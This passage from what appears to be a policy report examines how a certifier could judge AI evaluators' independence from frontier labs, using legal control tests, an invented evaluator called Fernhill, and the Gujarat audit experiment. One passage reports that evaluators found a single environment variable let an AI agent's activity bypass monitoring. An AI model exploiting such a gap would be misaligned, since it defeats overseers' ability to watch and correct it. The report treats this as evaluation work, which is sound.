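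METR's answer is correct but incomplete, because few people join a board without discussing it first. The certifier should ask when Christiano and OpenAI began discussing the seat. A reasonable reader would want to know if they were already doing so during the investigation, but there was nothing to disclose if OpenAI first approached him in September.

### What AEF-1 asks about staff

Transluce founded and chairs the forum behind AEF-1, according to its *Governance* page. METR contributed to AEF-1. The standard's checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the lab under evaluation or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman objects that this question misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could truthfully answer "no" in all three METR cases.

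The question improves on Rule 2-01's employment rules by including competitors. But it covers only people working on the evaluation, so it may miss a director who supervises them.

Bak-Coleman is right about the checklist, but AEF-1 also has a general duty to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. A job offer from the lab is plainly a potential conflict, so an evaluator that kept quiet about one could hardly claim to have followed the standard. But under a general duty, evaluators decide for themselves what counts. METR disclosed the job talks in November, but Cunningham's old job was missing from the May checklist. Specific questions would have produced an answer both times.

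| Case | AEF-1's question on simultaneous work | Rule 2-01, applied by analogy | One-year cooling-off period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor in job talks with Anthropic | Not caught | Probably fails the general standard | Would delay a move to some jobs at Anthropic |
| Former OpenAI employee | Not caught | Allowed, unless he assessed his own work | Barred from assessing OpenAI until about September 2026 |
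| Investigator married to a later board member | Not caught | Allowed on METR's dates, but not for later assessments | Doesn't apply to spouses |

### Friends and housemates

AI researchers in the San Francisco area often know each other socially. In a statement that Gyges quotes, METR acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also said that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail an accountant's test of independence, because an auditor who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would usually have a conflict of interest.

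The family rules in Rule 2-01 don't go that far, since they leave out friends, housemates and former partners. But the SEC has used the general standard against close personal relationships. In 2016 the audit firm Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle two such cases. One of its partners had become close friends with a client's finance chief, and they had taken holidays together with their families. Another partner had a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer.

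Gyges is right that a friendship can disqualify an auditor. But the auditors in the Ernst & Young cases were close to the managers they had to question, and METR's statement doesn't show that its assessors were close to the lab staff they assessed. Sharing a building is even weaker evidence of closeness. A certifier could ask each assessor about close friendships, shared homes and past relationships with the lab staff whose work they will assess. It should keep the answers confidential, because people will be less honest if they expect them to appear in a report.

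Gyges also mentions Holden Karnofsky, the former head of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR thanked him in some of its early work, and several METR employees used to have prominent roles at Coefficient Giving. No family rule would apply, because Karnofsky doesn't work for METR. Before letting any of those employees assess Anthropic, the certifier should find out whether they worked closely with him.

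### Shared directors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US competition law from 1914, bars anyone from being a director or officer of two competing corporations at once. In 2026 it applies only if each corporation has at least roughly $54 million in capital and retained profits, and it exempts companies with very small competing sales. Nobody has to prove that the shared director did anything wrong. In 2009 Eric Schmidt, then chief executive of Google, left Apple's board while the FTC was investigating whether his two roles broke this law.

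Section 8's ban is meant to stop competitors from coordinating through a shared director. A lab sells AI models and an evaluator tests them, so they don't normally compete, and section 8 would let one person sit on both boards. Most evaluators would also be too small for the ban to apply. But a shared director is more worrying here than between competitors, because the director would owe loyalty to both the evaluator writing the report and the lab it covers. A certifier should keep the automatic ban but apply it regardless of the organisations' size or whether they compete.

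People can also link one evaluator to another. Bak-Coleman notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was previously a founding adviser at Transluce. Anyone who asks one organisation for a second opinion on the other's work should know about this link, though it doesn't tie either to a lab.

### When a lab hires the whole team

In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders of Inflection, an AI start-up, and most of its staff. It took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology but bought no shares. Inflection carried on under new management. The UK's CMA decided in September 2024 that the team, its know-how and the licence together amounted to an "enterprise", so the deal counted as a merger. The CMA then cleared it because Inflection had been a weak competitor.

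Suppose a lab hires 15 of an evaluator's 20 staff and licenses its testing software. The evaluator would keep the same owners, board, bank account and certificate. But by the reasoning in the Inflection case, the lab might have acquired most of the evaluator. It is less clear that hiring the staff alone would be enough, because Microsoft also got a licence from Inflection.

Merger control probably wouldn't protect the evaluator. The CMA can review a deal only if it meets certain size tests, and its main concern is competition, so it could clear the deal even if the public lost one of its best sources of information about AI risk. The certifier has the simpler task of deciding whether the organisation it approved still has the people who made it competent. It should also ask what the departing staff know, because they may have spent months inside a rival of their new employer, who would be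 very interested in what they saw there.

### Disclosure, recusal and cooling-off in a small field

Curi reported that labs defend staff overlap by pointing to the small size of the field and the expertise of former lab staff. This is a good argument for letting evaluators hire such people, who know which logs to ask for and which tests labs tend to skip. But it doesn't justify keeping assessors on a team while they discuss a job with a lab, since those talks add nothing to their expertise. Nor does it justify letting assessors keep shares in a lab when they could sell them.

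How many assessors an evaluator loses to a cooling-off period depends on which labs the period covers. Suppose an evaluator has 30 assessors, and six of them left labs in the past year, two from each of three labs. If the certifier bars them only from assessing their former lab, the evaluator has 28 people for each of those three assessments. If it bars them from assessing any lab, only 24 are left. The narrower rule seems sufficient unless an assessor has kept shares in their former lab, because they could then gain from being harsh on a competitor.

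*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for cooling-off periods for staff who move in either direction between labs and evaluators. These periods are useful partly because AI changes quickly. After a year away, former staff will know less about the lab's current models and will have fewer colleagues there to protect.

Recusal, which means taking someone off a particular evaluation, is more precise. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) applies it to anyone with a financial interest in the organisation being evaluated. A certifier could extend it to job talks, close relatives and people's own past work. Recusal works well for one assessor among thirty, but badly for the head of a small evaluator, because the other staff depend on that person for promotion. If the head has a conflict, another organisation should review the report.

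Disclosure is the least burdensome remedy and excludes no one with expertise, so it suits older and weaker ties, such as a job that ended three years ago. But it leaves the conflict in place, so it is not enough on its own when an assessor is discussing a job with a lab. The assessor should have to report the first serious contact, whoever made it, and should stop working on that lab the same day.

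An assessor who has never spoken to the lab but hopes to work there has nothing to disclose and no reason to step aside. A cooling-off period for people leaving the evaluator can still help, because it delays any job the lab might offer as a reward for a favorable report.

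## Reaching a decision: one evaluator put through every test

An evaluator can hire a lab's former staff, run its tests on the lab's credits and take gifts from the lab's engineers in the same year. Even if a certifier finds none of these ties serious alone, it still has to decide whether the evaluator is independent.

Fernhill is an invented non-profit evaluator with several ties to one lab. Each year it receives $10 million in cash and $2 million in computing credits.

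| Source | Amount per year | Share of the $12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Computing credits from Lab A | $2 million | 16.7% |
| Gifts from Lab A's staff | $3 million | 25% |
| Grant from a foundation whose main donor holds Lab A shares | $4 million | 33.3% |
| Testing fees from Lab B | $1 million | 8.3% |
| Government grants | $2 million | 16.7% |

The foundation names two of Fernhill's five directors. The other three choose their own successors, and the board decides by simple majority. Four of Fernhill's 20 staff left Lab A within the past year. Lab A can end Fernhill's access to its models, including the credits, at 30 days' notice. It also reviews Fernhill's reports before publication. We assume for now that Lab A can comment on them but not block them.

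### How much of the support comes from Lab A

Lab A's share of the $12 million depends on whose money the certifier counts as Lab A's.

Lab A alone: $2 million ÷ $12 million = 16.7%

With its staff's gifts: ($2 million + $3 million) ÷ $12 million = 41.7%

With the foundation as well: ($2 million + $3 million + $4 million) ÷ $12 million = 75%

Lab A can withdraw only the 16.7% on its own, so the 75% is a reason to worry about bias, not a measure of Lab A's power.

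American banking law has a rule that would usually give a figure between 16.7% and 41.7%. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, decides which companies control banks. When a company holds at least 5% of a bank's votes, the Federal Reserve normally adds to the company's shares any held by its directors, senior managers, controlling shareholders and their immediate families, but not those held by ordinary employees. The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) explains that a company's managers are well placed to act with it as a single voting bloc.

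A certifier could treat gifts the same way. If $1 million of the staff gifts came from Lab A's directors and senior managers, Lab A's share would be $3 million of $12 million, or 25%. The foundation's grant would count toward that share only if the foundation's main donor controlled Lab A, and a donor with 1% of the shares doesn't.

### What each test finds

The table gives the probable result of each legal test for Lab A, and for the foundation where that matters.

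| Test | Result | Deciding fact | Change that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU research rules on independence | Independent | Lab A can't take Fernhill's decisions | One person controls both Lab A and Fernhill |
| EU ownership control assessment | No control, but Fernhill may have to declare financial dependence | Lab A can't block strategic decisions | Lab A gets a veto over the choice of chief executive |
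| EU linked enterprises | Not linked | Lab A can't appoint most of the board | Lab A controls the foundation, which gets a third seat |
| EU merger control | No decisive influence | Lab A has no shares, seats or vetoes to go with its credits | Lab A gets a lasting right to approve the whole budget |
| UK merger control | Material influence possible for Lab A, likely for the foundation | Lab A's 30-day notice; the foundation's seats and grant | Lab A guarantees access for several years; the foundation gives up its seats |
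| EU fines on parent companies | No presumption of influence | Lab A has no votes | Officials prove that Lab A directs Fernhill in practice |
| EU state aid (*Stardust Marine*) | No involvement shown | Nobody has traced a decision to Lab A | Emails show that Lab A got a test dropped |
| SEC Rule 12b-2 | Control unlikely | The board sets its own policy | The board routinely follows Lab A's instructions |
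| US merger filings | No control | The foundation names 40% of the directors, and Lab A none | The board shrinks to four, so the foundation names 50% |
| IFRS 10 | Lab A doesn't consolidate Fernhill | Lab A lacks power over Fernhill | Lab A gains that power and a return that varies with Fernhill's performance |
| EU audit fee limit, with credits counted as fees | Extra checks after three years | 16.7% is above the 15% threshold | The credits turn out to be worth less than their list price |
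| SEC Rule 2-01 | Depends on the four former employees | Whether they assess their own work or still hold Lab A shares | They sell the shares and stay away from anything they built |

Lab A doesn't control Fernhill under nine of these twelve tests, but a certifier should take little reassurance from that number. Most of the nine check for votes, board seats or vetoes. Lab A has none of these, so another test of the same kind would add almost no evidence that it lacks control.

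The audit fee result is fragile. If $2 million is the list price of the credits and other customers usually get 20% off, the credits are worth $1.6 million, and Lab A's share falls below the threshold:

$1.6 million ÷ $11.6 million = 13.8%

Fernhill depends on Lab A just as it did before. It runs the same tests on the same models, and Lab A can still stop the tests in a month.

Lab A's right to review reports could matter more than any of the percentages, especially if the contract lets Lab A block a report. The certifier also has to check which reports the right covers. Suppose the right covers any work that uses Lab A's credits, and Fernhill uses one of Lab A's models to grade answers from Lab B's model. Lab A could then comment on a report about its competitor before Lab B's customers had seen it.

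Adan and colleagues provide some evidence that this kind of dependence matters. In the African evaluation projects and international testing exercises they studied, groups that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, data, funding or model access had partial independence at most. This is partly because their definition of independence requires an evaluator to be able to keep its work going, but a certifier would probably want to require that too.

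### Ways to combine the findings

The simplest method is a single disqualifying line, such as a ban on any evaluator that gets 15% or more of its support from a lab. This is quick and predictable, but it invites people to stop just short of the line. American banking law is an example. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 covered companies that held 25% or more of the votes in at least two banks or controlled the election of most of those banks' directors. A company could stay under both lines and still direct a bank, so in 1970 Congress added a third ground, a "controlling influence" over management or policies.

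The Federal Reserve then had to apply that phrase by weighing votes, directors, contracts and business dealings together. To find control, it required only what an appeals court called "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank". This method can deal with almost any arrangement, but investors often couldn't tell in advance whether they would count as controlling a bank. Evaluators would have the same trouble. One official might certify Fernhill because Lab A has no seats on its board, while another might refuse because of the 30-day notice.

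A points score makes applicants easier to compare, and the European Commission's AI Office is developing one. Suppose a certifier awards up to 20 points each for ownership, governance, money, staff and access, with a pass mark of 60. Fernhill might get 20 for ownership, 15 for governance, 10 for money, 12 for staff and 3 for access, for a total of 60. If Lab A then gained the right to block reports, the access score might drop to zero and Fernhill would fail with 57. It could pass again if the foundation gave up a board seat, even though Lab A could still block every report.

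A minimum score for each tie would prevent that trade, but adding points still wouldn't account for the way one tie can make another more dangerous. A lab that supplies 2% of an evaluator's computing can probably be allowed a short notice period, but one that supplies half of it can't.

### The Federal Reserve's graduated presumptions

In 2020 the Federal Reserve published presumptions of control that account for how ties reinforce each other. They took effect on 30 September, according to *Fed Issues FAQs on Newly Effective Bank Control Framework Amendments* (ABA Banking Journal, 2020). The more votes an investor has in a company, the less business it can do with that company, and the fewer senior managers it can share with it, before the Federal Reserve presumes control. *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021) gives the thresholds, which are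 in section 225.32 of the banking regulations.

| Investor's share of the votes | Business dealings that trigger the presumption, as a share of the company's yearly revenue or expenses | Investor's employees or directors among the company's senior managers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to under 10% | 10% or more | Two, or one who is chief executive |
| 10% to under 15% | 5% or more, or any dealings not on market terms | Two, or one who is chief executive |
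| 15% to under 25% | 2% or more | One |

An investor with 25% or more of a bank's votes has control, whatever its other ties. If an investor has 6% of the votes and a contract that provides 8% of the bank's revenue, the Federal Reserve doesn't presume control. If the investor buys more shares and reaches 12%, the same contract triggers the presumption.

Some other ties trigger it once the investor holds 5% of the votes, including filling a quarter of the board or having a contractual right that significantly restricts the company's decisions. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control proceedings*, a right over hiring senior managers or over the company's choice of new activities may qualify, while a right to regular consultation may not. A person who worked for the investor within the past two years generally counts as its representative on the board.

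An investor can contest a presumption. It has 30 days to respond to a preliminary finding, and the Federal Reserve must hold a hearing or similar proceeding if the investor asks for one and important facts are in dispute. The Federal Reserve can also find control when no presumption applies, though it generally doesn't expect to.

Banks and investors objected that the limits on business dealings were too low. Some wanted the Federal Reserve to presume control only when an investor *threatened* to end a business relationship to get its way. The Federal Reserve declined to add a presumption about threats because it would make the rule more complex. A certifier has a better reason to decline, since a lab that can end access in 30 days may never need to threaten anyone. The critics did get the Federal Reserve to drop part of its proposal, which also counted dealings that were large for the investor.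 The final rule counts only those that are large for the company it invests in. Similarly, the test for the $2 million in credits is how much Fernhill needs them, even if they are trivial to Lab A.

### A version for evaluators without shares

Taken literally, the Federal Reserve's scale would create no presumption that Lab A controls Fernhill, because Fernhill has no shares and Lab A therefore has no votes. A few presumptions apply without votes, such as the one for a contract that lets one company run another, but Lab A has no such contract.

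A certifier has to replace votes with another measure in the left-hand column. Board seats are the nearest equivalent, but Lab A has no seats either. The lab's share of total support would work better because it measures how much support the lab could withdraw. That share should include credits at their market value and gifts from the lab's directors and senior managers.

The version below takes the 5% and 25% figures from American banking law and the 15% figure from the EU's audit rules. The other figures are only a starting point. *Frontier AI Auditing* says it isn't obvious what share of revenue should count as a threat to an AI auditor's independence, and there is no data yet to settle it.

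| Lab's share of support | Directors the lab may name | People who left the lab in the past year, as a share of those assessing it | Shortest notice for ending access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Under a quarter of the board | Up to a quarter | 30 days |
| 5% to under 15% | None, but it may send a non-voting observer | Up to a tenth | Six months |
| 15% to under 25% | None, and no observer | None | One year |
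| 25% or more | The certifier presumes dependence whatever the other ties | | |

An evaluator that exceeds any limit in its row would have to show why it is still independent. A right to block reports would disqualify the evaluator at every level, because no amount of other funding can offset that right.

Lab A provides 16.7% of Fernhill's support. At that level, no one who left Lab A in the past year may assess it, and Lab A must give a year's notice. Fernhill's current notice period is too short, and Fernhill also fails the first requirement if its four recent arrivals work on Lab A's models. It would pass if it moved them to other work and got the longer notice period. But if Lab A's senior people turned out to have given $1 million, the share would reach 25% and these changes would no longer be enough.

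Lab A could exploit a weakness in the scale. If Lab A cut the credits to $0.5 million, its share would fall to 4.8% of the $10.5 million total, and the 30-day notice would become acceptable under the scale. But Fernhill would still depend on Lab A for access to its unreleased models. The Federal Reserve keeps the right to look separately at relationships that are hard to replace and necessary for a company's core functions. A certifier needs the same right, and should use it whenever losing one lab's access would end an evaluator's main programme.

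On these facts the certifier should refuse to certify Fernhill as independent of Lab A, giving dependence as the reason and stating that it found no control. Lab B provides only 8.3% of the support and has no seats on the board, and none of the staff are known to have come from it recently. The certifier could approve Fernhill to assess Lab B if Lab B has to give six months' notice and Lab A has no say over reports about Lab B. Fernhill would still have to tell readers that many of its donors could gain from a harsh report on Lab B, which competes with Lab A.

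### Mistakes in both directions

A false positive occurs when a certifier refuses an evaluator that would have reported honestly, and a false negative when it approves one that a lab can sway. Stricter rules produce more false positives and fewer false negatives. How much harm each error does depends on how many evaluators there are and who chooses among them.

Imagine 12 qualified evaluators, nine of whom would report honestly under pressure and three of whom wouldn't. Each can do two assessments a year, and the labs need ten. A strict rule refuses all three unreliable evaluators, but also six honest ones. The three left can do only six assessments, so four don't happen. A lenient rule refuses one unreliable evaluator and one honest one. That leaves ten evaluators, more than enough to do the assessments, but two of those evaluators are unreliable.

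If someone assigned evaluators to labs at random, about two of the ten assessments would go to unreliable evaluators. If the labs choose, and look for the friendliest, the number could be four. So a certifier should be stricter when the lab picks the evaluator than when a public body or a pooled fund does. A missing assessment is also easier to notice than a softened one, which readers may trust for months.

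The pool of available staff may shrink. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators stay at labs continuously, which would occupy people who could otherwise move from one lab to the next. With fewer people available, each unnecessary refusal would do more harm.

Refusals can also lower the quality of the assessments that remain. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) describes this in research funding, where the best reviewers in a specialised field have often worked with the applicants. Strict conflict rules push funders toward more distant reviewers, who rely more on formal quality and the applicants' prestige. This is a practitioner's observation, not a measurement, but the same could plausibly happen in AI. An evaluator with no ties and little experience could confirm that a lab has a monitoring policy without discovering that the monitor doesn't work.

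According to Charnock and colleagues, METR discovered in its first embedded assessment at Anthropic that changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read when they run, made an AI agent's activity bypass monitoring entirely. METR said that some of the vulnerabilities it found would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. An outsider can acquire that knowledge with enough access, but a former employee may already have it.

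One way to keep such people is to set different limits for different roles. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many frontier AI experts own shares in the companies that develop it. It would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the lab they audit, but let other members of the team keep theirs if they disclose them. A former Lab A engineer with shares in the lab could then explain its logging system to Fernhill's assessors without deciding what they write about it in the report. This is weaker than a full ban, since an adviser can have considerable influence over a small team.

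The limits could also depend on the task. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared auditing in nine industries, including aviation and medical software. They found that public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the potential harm was great, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was costly. The study didn't measure whether those arrangements worked better. Still, it makes sense for a certifier to accept more false positives when a report will help decide whether a potentially dangerous model is safe to use, and fewer when an evaluator is only checking that a lab keeps proper records.

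### Which ties each test detects

A certifier that can use only a few tests should choose ones that cover different ties. UK merger control and Rule 2-01 make a good pair, because the UK test covers dependence on money and computing, and Rule 2-01 covers staff. Neither has a specific rule against a lab blocking reports, so the certifier would have to add one. It would also have to ask separately about donors who own a lab's shares, since they may be the source of $7 million of Fernhill's $12 million.

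In the table, "with another link" means the test counts a tie only alongside something else, as EU merger control does with supply contracts. The row for Rule 2-01 covers only its specific rules, since its general standard could apply to almost any tie. The table omits the tests used for EU fines and in *Stardust Marine*, which depend mainly on proof that somebody used their power.

| Test | Ownership | Board seats and vetoes | Money | Compute and access | Staff | Power over reports |
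|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU research rules | Detects | Detects | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| EU ownership control assessment | Detects | Detects | Detects | With another link | Misses | Misses |
| EU linked enterprises | Detects | Detects a board majority | Misses | Misses | With another link | Misses |
| EU merger control | Detects | Detects | With another link | With another link | Misses | Misses |
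| UK merger control | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects | With another link | With another link |
| SEC Rule 12b-2 | Detects | Detects | With another link | With another link | Misses | Misses |
| US merger filings | Detects | Detects half the board | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| IFRS 10 | Detects | Detects | With another link | With another link | With another link | Misses |
| EU audit fee limits | Misses | Misses | Detects | Misses | Misses | Misses |
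| SEC Rule 2-01 | Detects | Misses | Detects contingent fees | Misses | Detects | Misses |
| Federal Reserve rule as written | Detects | Detects a board majority; otherwise with another link | With another link | With another link | With another link | With another link |
| Version for evaluators without shares | Misses | Detects | Detects | Detects | With another link | Detects |

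## Checking the evidence, setting conditions and reopening the case

The certifier could refuse to certify Fernhill as independent of Lab A because it knew about the credits, the gifts and the 30-day notice. A real applicant might leave one of these out, because nobody there thought of it as a tie or because a contract forbids mentioning it. The certifier needs ways to find undeclared ties. It also needs options short of refusal, since an evaluator can often fix the problem once someone points it out.

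### What public records show

American non-profits file a yearly tax return that anyone can read. It covers income, directors and the best-paid staff, and many also have to list their large donors on a form called Schedule B. But most can keep donors' names and addresses out of the public version, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024). The certifier might learn that somebody gave an evaluator $3 million without learning who.

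Private foundations are an exception, because their Schedule B is public. If a foundation funds an evaluator, the certifier can look up who funds the foundation. This doesn't work for personal gifts, or for gifts through a donor-advised fund, where a charity holds a donor's money and makes grants at the donor's suggestion. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* explains that donors' names also become public if they appear in a non-profit's original application for tax exemption. That could identify a new evaluator's early backers.

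EU countries have to keep registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control an organisation. Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) describes the rules the EU adopted in 2024, under which a beneficial owner is anyone who has at least 25% of a company's shares or votes or controls it by other means. For foundations, the register entry covers the founders, the board and anyone else with control, which helps with evaluators that have no shareholders.

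A register that lists only people can miss a lab, though. Suppose a lab owns 40% of an evaluator and small investors own the rest. The lab itself has thousands of small shareholders, and nobody controls it. No individual reaches 25% of the evaluator, so the register may state that there is no beneficial owner and name the evaluator's senior managers instead. The lab would still be on the evaluator's own list of shareholders, so the certifier should always ask for that list.

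The certifier may not be able to see the register of beneficial owners. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ended general public access because it interfered too much with privacy. Applicants now have to show a legitimate interest in preventing money laundering or terrorist financing. The EU's *Specific access rules to beneficial ownership registers for persons with legitimate interest* (2024) presumes this interest for journalists and civil society groups working on these crimes. It also gives access to public authorities checking bidders for a contract, so a national authority that buys evaluations by tender could look up the bidders. It doesn't list certifiers, and checking whether a lab influences an evaluator has little to do with money laundering.

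Even people with a clear right to access have had trouble. Transparency International Ireland's *TI tested access to beneficial ownership registers in 14 EU countries* (2025) reports that Ireland refused a request. Since 10 November 2026, registers have had 12 working days to answer a first request, and can take another 12. Asking the evaluator is much quicker, because organisations created in the EU must hold this information themselves.

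In the United States, an investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares normally has to tell the SEC, either on Schedule 13D or on a shorter form for passive investors. Schedule 13D also covers the investor's plans for the company and any contracts about the shares. These filings would reveal a lab's 6% stake in a listed consulting firm, but nothing about a non-profit or a private start-up. If a lab sold shares to the public, the filings could also identify donors who owned more than 5% of it, but a donor with 1% could own shares worth billions of dollars without having to file.

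### What only the parties can supply

Grant agreements, side letters, access contracts and staff shareholdings rarely appear in public records. A private certifier has no power to demand such documents or to fine anyone for misleading it. The European Commission can do both when it reviews a merger, and in 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for giving it misleading information about the purchase of WhatsApp.

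| | European Commission, in merger cases | SEC | Private certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting documents | Can demand them and inspect offices | Can issue subpoenas for documents and testimony | Gets what the applicant and the lab agree to hand over |
| Reaching donors, banks and former staff | Can compel companies, including banks, but can interview individuals only if they agree | Yes | Only if they cooperate |
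| Punishing false answers | Fines of up to 1% of yearly turnover | Can seek penalties in court | Refusal, withdrawal or a claim for breach of contract |
| Reopening a decision | Can revoke an approval that rested on false information from a party | Can open a new investigation | Whenever its contract with the evaluator allows |

A public certifier, such as California's Government Operations Agency, has only the powers its statute gives it. But any certifier has an advantage over the other two authorities because the applicant wants to be certified. The certifier can refuse to consider an evaluator that won't produce its contracts.

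The certifier could also ask the lab and the evaluator separately for every payment, credit and contract between them over the past three years, and look for items that only one of them listed. Assessors could agree to let the lab check their names against its records of shares and options. The evaluator's large donors could sign a statement of their holdings in labs. If a donor refused, the certifier would have to decide whether the evaluator could manage without that donor's money.

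Sometimes the missing document belongs to a lab that won't release it. Kalkar and colleagues recommend letting evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company can't get a better result by withholding information. A certifier should likewise withhold the certificate when it can't see an important contract, even if the evaluator is not at fault. Otherwise labs would have a good reason to keep such contracts secret.

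Some influence leaves no written record. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, call for a protected channel for assessors to report attempted interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. An assessor might use it to report a phone call in which a lab's manager asked for a softer summary. Reports should go to the certifier, because an assessor may not trust a director who has to negotiate with the same lab next month.

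### Conditions short of refusal

Once the certifier knows about a tie, it can approve the evaluator on conditions. Each condition leaves something unsolved.

| Condition | Tie it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal of particular assessors | Staff | Colleagues may still defer to the person who stepped aside |
| Cap on income from one source | Money | Several donors may own shares in the same lab |
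| Guaranteed access for a fixed period | Compute and access | The pressure returns before renewal |
| Publication review only on listed grounds and by a deadline | Power over reports | The evaluator may soften a draft before the lab sees it |
| Removal of a veto or board seat | Governance | The board may still do what the lab prefers |
| Notice of changes | Any new tie | The evaluator may not recognise a change as a tie |
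| Fixed-term certificate | Ties that grow slowly | Problems can arise between reviews |
| Suspension or withdrawal | Serious or concealed ties | Readers may already have relied on the reports |

Merger authorities usually prefer remedies that change a company's structure, such as selling a business, to promises about future behaviour, because somebody has to monitor a promise. A certifier should also prefer structural changes where it can. The lab can give up a budget veto with one amendment to the grant agreement, whereas the certifier has to check at every assessment that a recused employee has kept to the recusal.

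The duty to report changes should cover lost income as well as new ties. Lab B pays Fernhill $1 million of its $12 million in support, or 8.3%. If the foundation and the government both stopped their grants, Fernhill's support would fall to $6 million:

$1 million ÷ $6 million = 16.7%

Lab B would have moved into a stricter band of the scale without paying any more. EU organisations have 28 days to report a change in their beneficial owners, and a similar deadline would work here. Job talks and threats to end access are more urgent, so the evaluator should report those within days.

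Certificates should also expire, for example after one or two years, so that the certifier has to re-examine ties that grew too gradually for anyone to report. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the designating body review some assessments chosen at random, along with high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints. Minor problems would get a deadline for correction, while serious or repeated ones would stop new assignments and could lead to the evaluator losing its status. Ohio's bill would likewise let the state revoke a licence if the holder's independence was compromised or its methods became obsolete.

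Suspension suits cases where the facts are still unclear, for example when an employee reports a side letter that the certifier hasn't seen. Withdrawal is appropriate if the evaluator hid the letter. In either case, the certifier should publish the date the tie began so readers can tell which earlier reports it might have affected.

A lab could also try to use these rules against a critic. If it offered jobs to three of a small evaluator's assessors, the evaluator would have to take all three off its work on that lab. The certifier should give the evaluator time to replace them and ask who started the job talks. Withdrawing the certificate at once would give the lab an easy way to get rid of an evaluator it disliked.

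### The Gujarat experiment

Rules like these can fail if the company still chooses and pays its checker. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting plants. The plants hired private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The auditors needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

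The system produced very unreliable reports anyway. Plants told researchers they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another arrangement at 473 plants over two years. They randomly put about half of the plants under new rules, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

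- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these back-checks earned more, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

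Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, they reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while back-checks found that 59% were. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement came from the rules and not just from better auditors.

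The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their water pollution. The share of readings within the limit didn't rise significantly, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part contributed, because they introduced the first three together. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They also doubt that the parts would work well alone. For example, auditors could take higher pay without reporting more accurately if nobody checked their readings.

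### What transfers to AI evaluation

Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. If only four evaluators can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and one has to step aside, a lab knows that its next evaluator will be one of the other three and could try to stay on good terms with all of them. Random assignment still stops the lab from rewarding one particular evaluator, but it leaves much less to chance than it did in Gujarat.

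Checking a fifth of the work would also be too little. If each audit has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor with 15 plants has about a 4% chance of avoiding them all in a year. An evaluator that does two assessments has a 64% chance:

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

With so few assessments, a certifier could afford to have another evaluator repeat part of every important one.

A pollution reading can be plainly wrong, whereas two evaluators who disagree about a model's overall risk may both have reported honestly. Back-checks would therefore work best for narrow questions, such as whether a known trick still gets past a lab's monitoring. An accuracy bonus would be risky for broad judgements because it could reward evaluators for guessing what their colleagues will say.

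New evaluators also need time to learn a lab's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors have high start-up costs, as in financial auditing. An embedded evaluator might reasonably stay two or three years before someone else takes over.

Gujarat's regulator could also act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once for violations. Few AI evaluators are backed by an authority with such powers. Better ways of assigning evaluators could make their reports more honest, but labs may not change their behaviour if they can ignore those reports.

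### Proposals for separate payment

Koivula and Tlaie would have labs pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest a contribution of 0.05% of each lab's capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spends $100 billion would pay:

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI labs, could provide the fund's initial money, and an independent non-profit would run it. Evaluators that work with only one lab would have to rotate after a set period.

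The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from labs and assign auditors to audits. Labs would choose whether to opt in to the fees. This makes the scheme easier to start, but a lab could leave after a harsh report unless the terms committed it for several years.

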